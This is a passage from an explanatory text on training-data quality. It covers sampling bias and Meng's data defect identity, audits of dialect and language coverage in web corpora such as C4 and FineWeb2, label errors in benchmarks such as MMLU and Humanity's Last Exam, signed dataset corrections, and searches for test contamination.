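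Coverage is how much of the target population a collection method can reach. A web crawler can't reach a conversation in a clinic, however long it runs. Selection bias occurs when the records in a corpus differ systematically from those left out. For example, a crawler is more likely to find a teaching hospital's website than a village health worker's blog, because more pages link to the hospital.

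### The cost of a slightly biased sample

Suppose somebody wants the average of a quantity $G$ over a population of $N$ members, but has records for only $n$ of them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of the sample average is exactly

$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \rho_{R,G} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

Here $f = n/N$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of $G$, which measures how widely $G$ varies across the population. $R$ is 1 for members in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The correlation between $R$ and $G$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is zero if a member's value of $G$ is unrelated to whether the member is in the sample.

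The derivation is short. The sample average equals the population average of $RG$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the population average of $G$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$, also divided by $f$:

$$\frac{\overline{RG}}{f} - \bar G_N = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f} = \frac{\rho_{R,G}\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma_G}{f}$$

The last step uses the standard deviation of $R$, which is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. The result holds no matter how the sample came about, provided the recorded values are correct.

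Meng applies it to the 2016 US presidential election, with about 231.6 million eligible voters. Suppose half of them support Donald Trump and the polls reach 1% of all voters, or 2.3 million people. Trump's supporters are slightly less likely to answer: 0.95% of them do, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The correlation is only −0.005, about what Meng estimated from a large survey of that election, but the polls would put Trump's support at 47.5% instead of 50%:

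$$-0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}} \times 0.5 \approx -0.025$$

A random sample of 400 voters would typically miss by the same 2.5 percentage points. In general, a biased sample is worth a random sample of about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho_{R,G}^2}$$

which gives 404 in this case. A pollster who used the textbook formula for 2.3 million random answers would report a margin of error below a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

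With the same correlation, larger samples of the same voters would be worth the following:

| Share of voters in the sample | Number of voters | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 million | 404 |
| 10% | 23 million | 4,444 |
| 50% | 116 million | 40,000 |
| 99% | 229 million | 3.9 million |

The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that a sample covering 99% of a population can be expected to be accurate even if it is a little biased, but people wrongly infer from this that any very large sample must be nearly as good.

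If the pollsters hashed and signed their 2.3 million answers, every term in the identity would stay the same, because the same people would be in the sample. No one could calculate the correlation from the signed file either, because everyone in it has $R = 1$, so $R$ does not vary. Meng could estimate the correlation for 2016 only because the election result later showed how the country had voted.

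Using signatures to choose records is different, because it changes what is in the sample. In the earlier medicine-box example, keeping only pictures with credentials raised the share of marketing pictures from 10% to 82%. The correlation between being kept and being a marketing picture was 0.38. On average, a single picture drawn at random would give a better estimate of the marketing share than the 24,500 that remained.

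### How far the identity applies to language models

The identity concerns an estimate of one average, so it does not imply that a corpus of billions of web pages is worth only 400 pages to the developer of a language model. A language model learns to predict the next word in a great many contexts. To learn Yoruba grammar, it needs enough Yoruba text, and it could have enough even if Yoruba made up far too small a share of the corpus. Meng treats predictions about individuals as a harder problem, which he leaves to a later paper, and describes measuring data defects for anything other than averages as an open problem. The identity also requires a population with a definite size, and nobody can count all the text that a general model should learn from.

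Representativeness matters more when a model has to reproduce a frequency, such as how often a fever in Ibadan turns out to be malaria. If severe cases are more likely to appear online, adding pages from the same sources won't correct the model's estimate. The correlation between what gets into the corpus and what is being estimated depends on the question, so a corpus that is badly skewed on malaria may be barely skewed on the spelling of drug names.

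### The 2021 audit of C4

In 2019 Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and used it to train its T5 language models. Its developers released scripts for recreating the corpus, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published three versions that anyone could download:

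| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pages identified as English, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The filters removed fragments, placeholder text and very short pages. The blocklist removed any document that contained even one of its "bad" words. Its compilers first wrote the list to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

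Dodge and colleagues first examined the web addresses and found that Google's patent site supplied more text than any other website. Another patent site was in the top ten, and Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers were also prominent. The 25 largest sources overlapped little with the 25 most visited websites, so the corpus was a poor guide to what people read.

They then looked up where 175,000 randomly chosen pages were hosted. Just over half (51.3%) were in the United States. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States, but for every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, India had 340, the Philippines 10, Pakistan 6 and Nigeria 3. These figures exaggerate the gap, because a newspaper in Lagos may rent a server in Virginia. To date the pages, they used the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, which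 had copies of about 65% of them. By that measure, 92% of the text came from the decade before the study.

Researchers used software to sort 100,000 of the documents that the blocklist had removed into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. The blocklist was most likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of removed documents that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

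Finally, they used a classifier trained on tweets and US census data to estimate which variety of English each document was in:

| Variety of English | Share the blocklist removed | Share of final C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Dodge and colleagues could calculate these removal rates because they had a version of C4 from before blocklist filtering. Even thorough records of the pages in the final corpus would not have revealed the rates. The researchers concluded that C4 was "by no means representative of English-speaking world", recommended against blocklists, and urged curators to document what they exclude as well as what they include.

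### Dialects in newer corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same classifier to twelve open corpora. African American English made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Thirteen of the sixteen automatic filters they tested, including several quality classifiers, were more likely to discard African American English than mainstream white English.

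Filters don't account for most of the shortage, however. Without the blocklist, the share in C4 was still only 0.11%. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more, since few transcripts of everyday speech are online.

Even these shares are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had selected. They found features of African American English in 45% of the texts where the classifier was 50–60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The annotators judged that about half of the texts in final C4 that did contain these features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-made, and some were from companies imitating the dialect on social media.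 About 12% of the documents the classifier had selected overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. Adding lyrics and advertisements could therefore raise the measured share while making the corpus less representative of ordinary speech.

### Languages and regions in newer corpora

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024. It excludes English, which has its own corpus, and contains five billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 of those combinations have at least 10,000 documents.

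The amount of text in each language bears little relation to its number of speakers. Italian has 239 million documents, while Hindi, which has several times as many speakers, has 22 million. Welsh has 832,000 documents, almost twice as many as Amharic, although fewer than a million people speak Welsh and tens of millions speak Amharic. Yoruba is not among the 80 largest languages by file size, so it has less text than Central Kurdish, which is 80th with 2.39 gigabytes. Middle High German, which died out around 1500, has 3.41 gigabytes and ranks above Swahili, although the language identifier may have mislabelled some of that text.

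Much of the text is also narrow in ways the totals don't show. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. A model trained on such text could learn to write like a Bible translation but lack everyday words, such as one for a headache. Penedo and colleagues attribute this narrowness to the lack of other online text in many of these languages, and to the language identifier, which was trained to recognize some of them mainly from the Bible.

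Common Crawl publishes page counts by web address. In its 2026 crawls, 29.7% of pages had European country addresses, such as .de, compared with 8.9% for Asia, 3.0% for South America and 0.6% for Africa. Africa's share has grown from 0.03% in 2009 but is still tiny for a continent with nearly a fifth of the world's people. Another 45% of pages are on .com and .net, which don't belong to any country, so a clinic in Ibadan with a .com address doesn't count towards Africa's share.

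Whether such figures show bias depends on what the corpus is meant to represent. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) states on behalf of Common Crawl that its dataset should be "representative of the open web". Penedo and colleagues found that about 40% of its documents up to April 2024 were in English. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that English makes up 20% of all web pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. Common Crawl's share of English is therefore about twice the web's by OBDILCI's estimate and somewhat below it by W3Techs'. The estimates differ partly because OBDILCI counts pages and W3Techs counts sites. OBDILCI's own figures also vary with how the web is defined. Chinese makes up 19% of pages overall, but under 3% on the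 million most visited sites.

The crawler's rules add a further bias. It follows websites' instructions and is designed to avoid overloading their servers, so highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented, as Common Crawl acknowledges.

### Measuring and correcting the imbalance

Provenance records help in assessing representativeness because they let people count a corpus's pages by attributes such as source and language. The index to Common Crawl's April 2026 crawl has a row for each of about 2.19 billion pages, with fields for the address, language and time of capture. Hugging Face reports that anyone can run a count over the entire index in a few minutes for a few cents.

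The address field doesn't reveal an author's dialect or home town, and asking authors for such details could put some of them at risk. The capture time may be years after the page was written. Language counts depend on the accuracy of the software that assigns the language tags. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) tests that accuracy in 109 languages. Common Crawl's own software recognises only 160 languages, so its counts can't show a shortage of any others.

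Once the auditor has a count and a target, the developer can reweight the corpus by giving each group $g$ the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{target share of } g}{\text{share of } g \text{ in the corpus}}$$

Suppose 90% of the medical pages in a corpus come from American sites and 10% from Nigerian ones, and the developer wants equal shares. The developer gives American pages a weight of 0.56 and Nigerian pages a weight of 5, so the model trains on each Nigerian page nine times as often as on each American one.

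Uneven weights have a cost. For a weighted average, Meng shows that they multiply the error by

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{CV^2}{1-f}}$$

where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In this example, with a small $f$, the factor is about 1.67. The weights therefore help only if they reduce the data defect correlation by more than 40%. They may well do so if the original bias was mostly about country. If the Nigerian pages all come from private hospitals in Lagos, however, the weights will increase the influence of those hospitals and leave rural patients as poorly represented as before. For a language whose text is mostly scripture, a higher weight means more scripture.

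Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing altogether, because the formula would divide by zero, so somebody has to collect the missing text. In December 2024, Common Crawl launched its Web Languages Project to reduce the overrepresentation of English by asking speakers of other languages to suggest websites. Vaughan (2025) reports that 67 people had made 266 contributions, which added more than 4,700 addresses to the list from which the crawler starts. These addresses are few compared with two billion pages, but the crawler can follow links from each address.

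Developers already use language fields to select documents differently by language. For *Apertus* (2025), a family of open multilingual models, they kept only the best-scoring 10% or 33% of FineWeb2 documents in 20 widely available languages and sampled documents in other languages at random. Developers who can't publish their data may still be able to prove each group's share of it cryptographically.

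### Choosing a target

Many developers don't want a corpus that mirrors the web or the world. The web is full of advertisements and repeated text, and a corpus that divided its text among languages by their number of speakers would contain very little of most languages. A developer of a general model may reasonably choose whatever mixture produces the best model, and some evidence suggests that this mixture differs from the web's proportions. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), training a three-billion-parameter model on a larger share of text in less common languages improved even its English results. Penedo and colleagues got better models by repeating some documents up to ten times, which moved their corpus further from the crawled web.

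Members of a group don't always want more of their text included. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American English without its speakers' consent could expose private information or spread caricatures. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so a developer might aim for a model that understands the dialect without imitating it.

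These are good reasons to reject proportional representation, but "the best model" is also a target, and whom it serves depends on the tests used to measure it. Penedo and colleagues designed their filters using tests in nine languages and checked the results in five more. They explain that many other languages had no suitable tests or too little text. Yoruba was not among the fourteen, so the filters could have harmed Yoruba text without affecting the scores. Deas and colleagues make a similar point about African American English. The usual tests contain hardly any of it, so developers who choose data by test scores have little reason to keep it.

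A developer therefore needs to state the target before an auditor can say whether a corpus meets it. The company behind the Yoruba assistant might ask for a mix of dialects that matches its expected patients, a minimum amount of text by native speakers, or equally accurate answers in Yoruba and English. An auditor could use good provenance records to check the amount of text by native speakers. Checking the mix of dialects would also require figures on which dialects the patients speak, and checking for equal accuracy would require a medical test in Yoruba, which somebody may first have to write.

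## Label errors in verified datasets

A label is the part of a record that a model learns to predict or that a tester marks the model's output against. In a medical test in Yoruba, the labels would be the correct answers to the questions. A photograph's label may be a class name such as "ampicillin" or a whole caption, and a web page's label may be a language tag. In preference data, which developers use to teach chatbots what people like, each record holds two replies to the same request, and the label shows which one somebody preferred.

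A signature verifies only that a label is the one the curator recorded, so someone still has to check whether the label is correct. Because most datasets are too large to recheck in full, auditors first use software to pick out suspicious labels.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely applicable way to find label errors. The auditor divides the dataset into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and uses it to predict the classes of the records in the fifth. The auditor repeats this with each part held out in turn, so that every record's prediction comes from a model that was not trained on its label, because a model trained on a wrong label might reproduce it.

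The auditor then sets a threshold for each class $j$. It is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ among the $n_j$ records labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{k \,:\, \tilde y_k = j} \hat p_k(j)$$

Here $\tilde y_k$ is the recorded label of record $k$, and $\hat p_k(j)$ is the model's probability that the record belongs to class $j$. If the model's probabilities for a class are generally low, that class gets a lower threshold.

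Suppose a dataset has ten photographs of medicine boxes, five labelled "amoxicillin" and five "ampicillin".

| Photograph | Recorded label | Probability of amoxicillin | Probability of ampicillin | Suspected true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amoxicillin | 0.95 | 0.05 | amoxicillin |
| 2 | amoxicillin | 0.90 | 0.10 | amoxicillin |
| 3 | amoxicillin | 0.85 | 0.15 | amoxicillin |
| 4 | amoxicillin | 0.80 | 0.20 | amoxicillin |
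| 5 | amoxicillin | 0.10 | 0.90 | ampicillin |
| 6 | ampicillin | 0.10 | 0.90 | ampicillin |
| 7 | ampicillin | 0.20 | 0.80 | ampicillin |
| 8 | ampicillin | 0.30 | 0.70 | ampicillin |
| 9 | ampicillin | 0.45 | 0.55 | none |
| 10 | ampicillin | 0.70 | 0.30 | none |

The thresholds are 0.72 for amoxicillin and 0.65 for ampicillin. A photograph gets a suspected true label only if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. The model thinks photograph 10 is probably amoxicillin, but 0.70 falls just short, so the auditor leaves it out of the count. The other eight give this table:

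| Recorded label | Suspected amoxicillin | Suspected ampicillin |
|---|---|---|
| amoxicillin | 4 | 1 |
| ampicillin | 0 | 3 |

The auditor scales each row to match the number of recorded labels, so the second row becomes 0 and 5. One label in ten then appears to be wrong. To choose which label to check, the auditor takes the probability of each photograph's recorded class and subtracts the highest probability for any other class. Photograph 5 has the lowest result (−0.8), so it goes to a human reviewer, who may find ampicillin in the picture, or amoxicillin in an unfamiliar box.

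The method assumes that every record has one true class and that the chance of a mistake depends only on that class, but people are more likely to mislabel a blurred photograph than a sharp one. The method can also miss a consistent mistake. If the annotators had labelled every box of one brand wrongly, the model would learn the wrong label from the other boxes and predict it for each one.

### Ten well-known test sets

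Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten datasets that researchers used to evaluate models. They showed each software-flagged record they checked to five online workers, and counted an error if fewer than three agreed with the recorded label. On average, the workers confirmed errors in about half of these records.

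| Dataset | Contents | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
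| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which is a lower limit because the software misses some errors. When experts looked at ImageNet pictures that the software had not flagged, they rejected 16% of the labels, which would bring ImageNet's total error rate to about 20%. That figure needs care because, in more than half of those cases, the experts thought that both the recorded label and the model's alternative applied.

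In the study's best-known result, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the whole test set, but reversed it on the pictures that had been mislabelled and had a clear correction. On those pictures, the large model NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' habitual mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on a whole test set if such mislabelled pictures made up about 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

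### Corrected language benchmarks

Such audits have since shifted their main focus from image classifiers to language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), fourteen experts rechecked 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology the share was 57%, including a question that suggested sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

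Scoring models only on the sound virology questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to joint first. But only about 43 questions were left, so a single answer separated first place from fifth.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a revision of fifteen benchmarks. In several, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, more questions were faulty than leading models got wrong. If 5% of a test's questions are faulty and a model gets only 3% wrong, it must be getting credit for some faulty questions, by luck or because it has learned the expected answers.

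Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' scores to find faulty questions. If models that do well overall tend to miss a question that weaker models get right, the answer key may be wrong. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions this method flagged. The method assumes that a test measures one skill, so it could wrongly flag a question that tests a different one, such as a lone question about Yoruba medical terms in an English exam. Truong and colleagues also point out that correcting GSM8K moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-last place to second.

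*Jais 3* (2026) reports that the developers of an Arabic model used three leading AI models to review test questions. For about half of the questions the developers removed, at least two of the reviewers flagged the reference answer as wrong. The review covered only questions that at least one strong model answered differently from the reference, so it could not find a wrong reference answer that every strong model matched.

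### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions by nearly 1,000 specialists. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, accepted only questions that defeated leading models, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). This rule has an awkward side effect. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It keeps all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly doesn't match the key. The share of wrong keys therefore rises from 5% to 21%:

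$$\frac{50}{50 + 190} \approx 0.21$$

Reviewers might have caught these, but the makers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. Later checks produced very different figures, partly because they counted different things:

| Source | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's makers | Whole public set (estimate) | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
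| HLE's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | The same, after review by several experts | about 18% |
| HLE's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagreed | 25% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | The reference answer was wrong or physically impossible | 16% |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 physics questions | The question or the answer was defective | at least 43% |

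*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts only faulty answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also counts questions that omit a necessary assumption. For example, a question in another physics benchmark asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four.

Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine the 98 HLE questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed at every attempt. The physicists attributed 86 of the failures to the benchmark, 4 to the automatic grader and only 8 to the model. Without the 86 defective questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of that rise comes from the removal itself, since dropping 86 failures from 202 questions would lift a score of 47.3% to about 82%. The new score therefore depends on the physicists' judgement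 of those 86 questions. Ansari and colleagues defend that judgement by noting that for many of them the model's solution was correct and the reference solution wrong. But they didn't look for defective questions among those the model had passed.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They certified 668 unchanged and 1,143 after revision, and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answers, because some revisions affected only the worked explanation, which graders ignore. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer.

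### Preferences between answers

Preference labels are harder to check because they record a choice rather than a fact. One approach in *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) has an AI model score both replies and flags the label if the rejected reply scores higher. Another uses a vote among six reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences.

The number of label errors an audit finds depends heavily on who judges. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot replies. Software flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs. One AI judge confirmed 191 as errors, but at least two of three judges agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. A curator who reversed every label that such judges rejected would replace some of the people's preferences with the judges'.

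Estimates for whole collections vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4% of labels are noisy in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Each label is a choice between two replies, so choosing at random would get about 50% wrong. Either the labels in SHP carry almost no information, or the estimate counts differences of taste as noise.

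A developer can't rely on the finished reward model to reveal bad preference labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Language tags

A language identifier that is rarely wrong can still contaminate the data for a language with few pages in a crawl. Suppose a crawl contains a billion English pages and 100,000 Yoruba ones. If the identifier recognises all the Yoruba but tags one English page in 10,000 as Yoruba, it adds 100,000 English pages to the Yoruba collection, making it half English. Measuring coverage by counting tags would then give twice the true amount of Yoruba.

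For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Julia Kreutzer and colleagues recruited people, including speakers of the languages, to read samples from web-crawled datasets. CCAligned was the worst of the translation datasets. On average across the languages they checked, 31.4% of its content was not language and another 9.4% was in the wrong language. Smaller languages tended to have worse data. An average over sentences can hide this when one language supplies much of the data, as English did in OSCAR, another of the datasets, with 43% of the sentences.

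*GlotCC* (2024), which introduces a web corpus for minority languages, reports a newer and more encouraging audit. Across 653 sampled languages, an average of 93% of the text checked was in the right language, and in at least half of the languages all of it was. But the auditors were checking their own corpus and often had no speaker to consult, so they relied on clues such as web addresses and the language code in a page's source. They also left out languages they couldn't identify, which may well include some of the worst cases.

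### Errors and reasonable disagreement

Some labels that auditors reject are not mistakes. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical exam questions in which one AI model looked for faulty answer keys and another defended them. Among 445 questions on which leading models disagreed, 60 objections survived. Only four of the 60 disputed keys were plainly wrong, and two were outdated. Another 39 questions were ambiguous or flawed, and 15 had a second answer that was just as defensible. Clinicians had yet to review the results.

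Even experts looking for faults may disagree on what a fault is. Gema and colleagues measured agreement between their reviewers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether questions were faulty was 1.0 for formal logic but 0.64 for human sexuality.

One of the corrected HLE questions concerned a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was less than always, because computer hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is correct in theory, though an engineer might still see an occasional rejection in a real system. A clearer question would have specified whether it meant theory or practice.

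Confident learning can't settle such cases because it assumes a single true label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 pictures confident learning flagged did not match the errors people recognised. A soft label instead records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If seven of ten doctors would send a patient to hospital and three would not, a majority label treats the three as errors, while a soft label keeps the split. Soft labels are useful only if each annotator judged the record carefully, because the shares don't distinguish careless mistakes from considered disagreement.

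### How provenance locates bad batches

A provenance record can help distinguish slips from disagreement and find where the slips came from. Suppose 50 students each labelled 1,000 photographs of medicine boxes, and 1,500 of the 50,000 labels are wrong, including 600 by one student who misunderstood the instructions. An auditor who rechecks 1,000 labels at random will find about 30 errors. Without knowing who entered each label, she can conclude only that about 3% are wrong. If the record has a code for each annotator, she will see that about 12 of the 30 errors came from one person who did 2% of the work. Relabelling that student's 1,000 photographs would remove 40% of the errors in the dataset.

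The version of the instructions also matters. If the student had followed an earlier one, the curator would be at fault, and other students who used it might have made the same mistake. Agreement figures for each batch would show where two annotators had often differed, but not where both had made the same error.

HLE's makers treated a contributor's low acceptance rate as one sign of weak questions, then removed or revised other questions with similar problems. Gema and colleagues traced some faults in MMLU to software that had split questions in the wrong place, but found many others hard to explain because the dataset's creators had documented the labelling so poorly.

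### Corrections and fixed hashes

Correcting a label changes the dataset's hash, so software that accepts only the old hash will reject the corrected copy and keep accepting the faulty one. Truong and colleagues observe that curators rarely revise benchmarks after release, so most users have little reason to look for a newer version.

Curators can handle this by giving each version its own number and signed root, and by publishing a signed correction with every change. Each correction would name the record, the old and new labels, the reason for the change, and the roots before and after. Zhai and colleagues already publish much of this information for HLE, including which part of each question they changed and what kind of error they found.

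A Merkle tree lets users confirm that a correction changed nothing else. For a dataset of about a million records, the curator supplies the old leaf, the new leaf and the 20 hashes needed to check a single record. The user then checks that combining these hashes with the old leaf gives the old root, and that combining them with the new leaf gives the new root. If both match, every other record is unchanged. The curator can repeat this for each further correction, as long as the records keep their identifiers and order. Some older datasets lack stable identifiers and a fixed order. Northcutt and colleagues had to create their own index files for IMDB, QuickDraw and Caltech-256 so that others could tell which records they had corrected.

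If a fault is serious, the curator can issue a withdrawal notice, a signed statement that nobody should use a particular version for new work. The notice can't invalidate the old signature, so it is effective only if the checking software looks for notices before accepting a dataset. A training script that contains the old hash and runs on files downloaded years ago may never check for one.

Deleting the old version altogether would prevent researchers from reproducing earlier results. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 24.9% on the original text questions of HLE and 36.4% on the revised ones, so a score means little unless the tester names the version. The hash identifies the version precisely. Naming the version will matter more with HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version that the makers announced in January 2026. A withdrawal notice could therefore bar an old version from new training and testing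 but keep it available for comparison.

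## Contamination: test questions, illegal images and spam

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well from memory. Its score is then a poor guide to how it will handle new questions, even if the test's answers are correct. Auditors search training data for test questions, illegal images, private information and spam.

### How auditors search for test questions

Auditors look for test questions in a web corpus by searching for sequences of words or characters that appear in both. Comparing hashes rarely works, because a page that quotes a question usually contains other text too, so its hash differs from the question's.

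Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used sequences of 50 characters. Their program takes 50 characters from the start of a question, moves forward one word, takes another 50, and continues to the end. It then looks up each sequence in an index of the corpus and calculates

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of the question's sequences found in the corpus}}{\text{number of sequences in the question}}$$

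They call a question clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious if it is in between.

For example, the question "A nurse in Ibadan has 240 tablets and gives each patient 6. How many patients can she treat?" is 92 characters long and produces nine sequences. If a page copies it exactly, all nine match and the question counts as dirty. If the page has 360 tablets instead of 240, only the last three match and the question counts as suspicious. If the page also has "hands" instead of "gives", nothing matches and the question counts as clean, although a model that has learned to solve one version can solve the other. The search would also miss a Yoruba translation.

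Xu and colleagues searched for 24 benchmarks in several corpora, using at most 1,000 entries from each. The table gives the percentage of dirty entries for seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (text to 2022) | January 2025 crawl | Next 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
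| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

SQuAD tests reading comprehension with passages from Wikipedia, and Xu and colleagues searched the corpus for the passages, not the questions. The 40.1% may mean little more than that the corpus contains a lot of Wikipedia.

Across all the benchmarks, an AI model classified 83% of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline as appearing with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and another 11% as appearing without an answer. Some questions were online before the benchmark existed, because its makers had taken them from websites. Others appeared online later, when quiz sites reused them or papers and blogs printed them as examples.

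### An early survey of ten corpora

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, ran sixteen analyses on ten English corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. In one analysis, they searched four of the corpora for 82 test sets. They counted a test example as contaminated if all its parts, such as the two sentences a model must compare, appeared in the same document. Fifteen test sets had at least 5% of their examples in one of the corpora. RedPajama contained more than half of the examples from eight of these, and every example from COPA, a test of reasoning about causes. Elazar and colleagues report that the other 67 test sets did not appear. Their method also required exact matches, so it could not have found reworded copies.

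Another analysis used hashes, which are well suited to finding identical documents. More than 60% of the documents in the Pile were duplicates, mostly because its curators repeated some sources on purpose. About 50% were duplicates in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions. OSCAR contained 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors to register before logging in. Many duplicates were automatic messages that websites sent to turn the crawler away. A provenance record for such a page would correctly name the website, even though the crawler had saved none of its articles.

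### Reworded questions

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared meanings to find copies that share no wording. They computed an embedding for each test question and each piece of training text, and picked out the training texts with the most similar embeddings. They then used an AI model to judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. They searched about 260 gigabytes of text used to train Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. This was 1% of its pretraining data and all the data from later stages.

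They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. The true share for CodeForces is probably higher, since they judged only the closest matches. They then tried the filters that developers use to remove test questions. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

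The definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard problem in programming courses. A model that learned the method from a tutorial hasn't cheated in any ordinary sense, but its answer doesn't show that it can handle an unfamiliar task.

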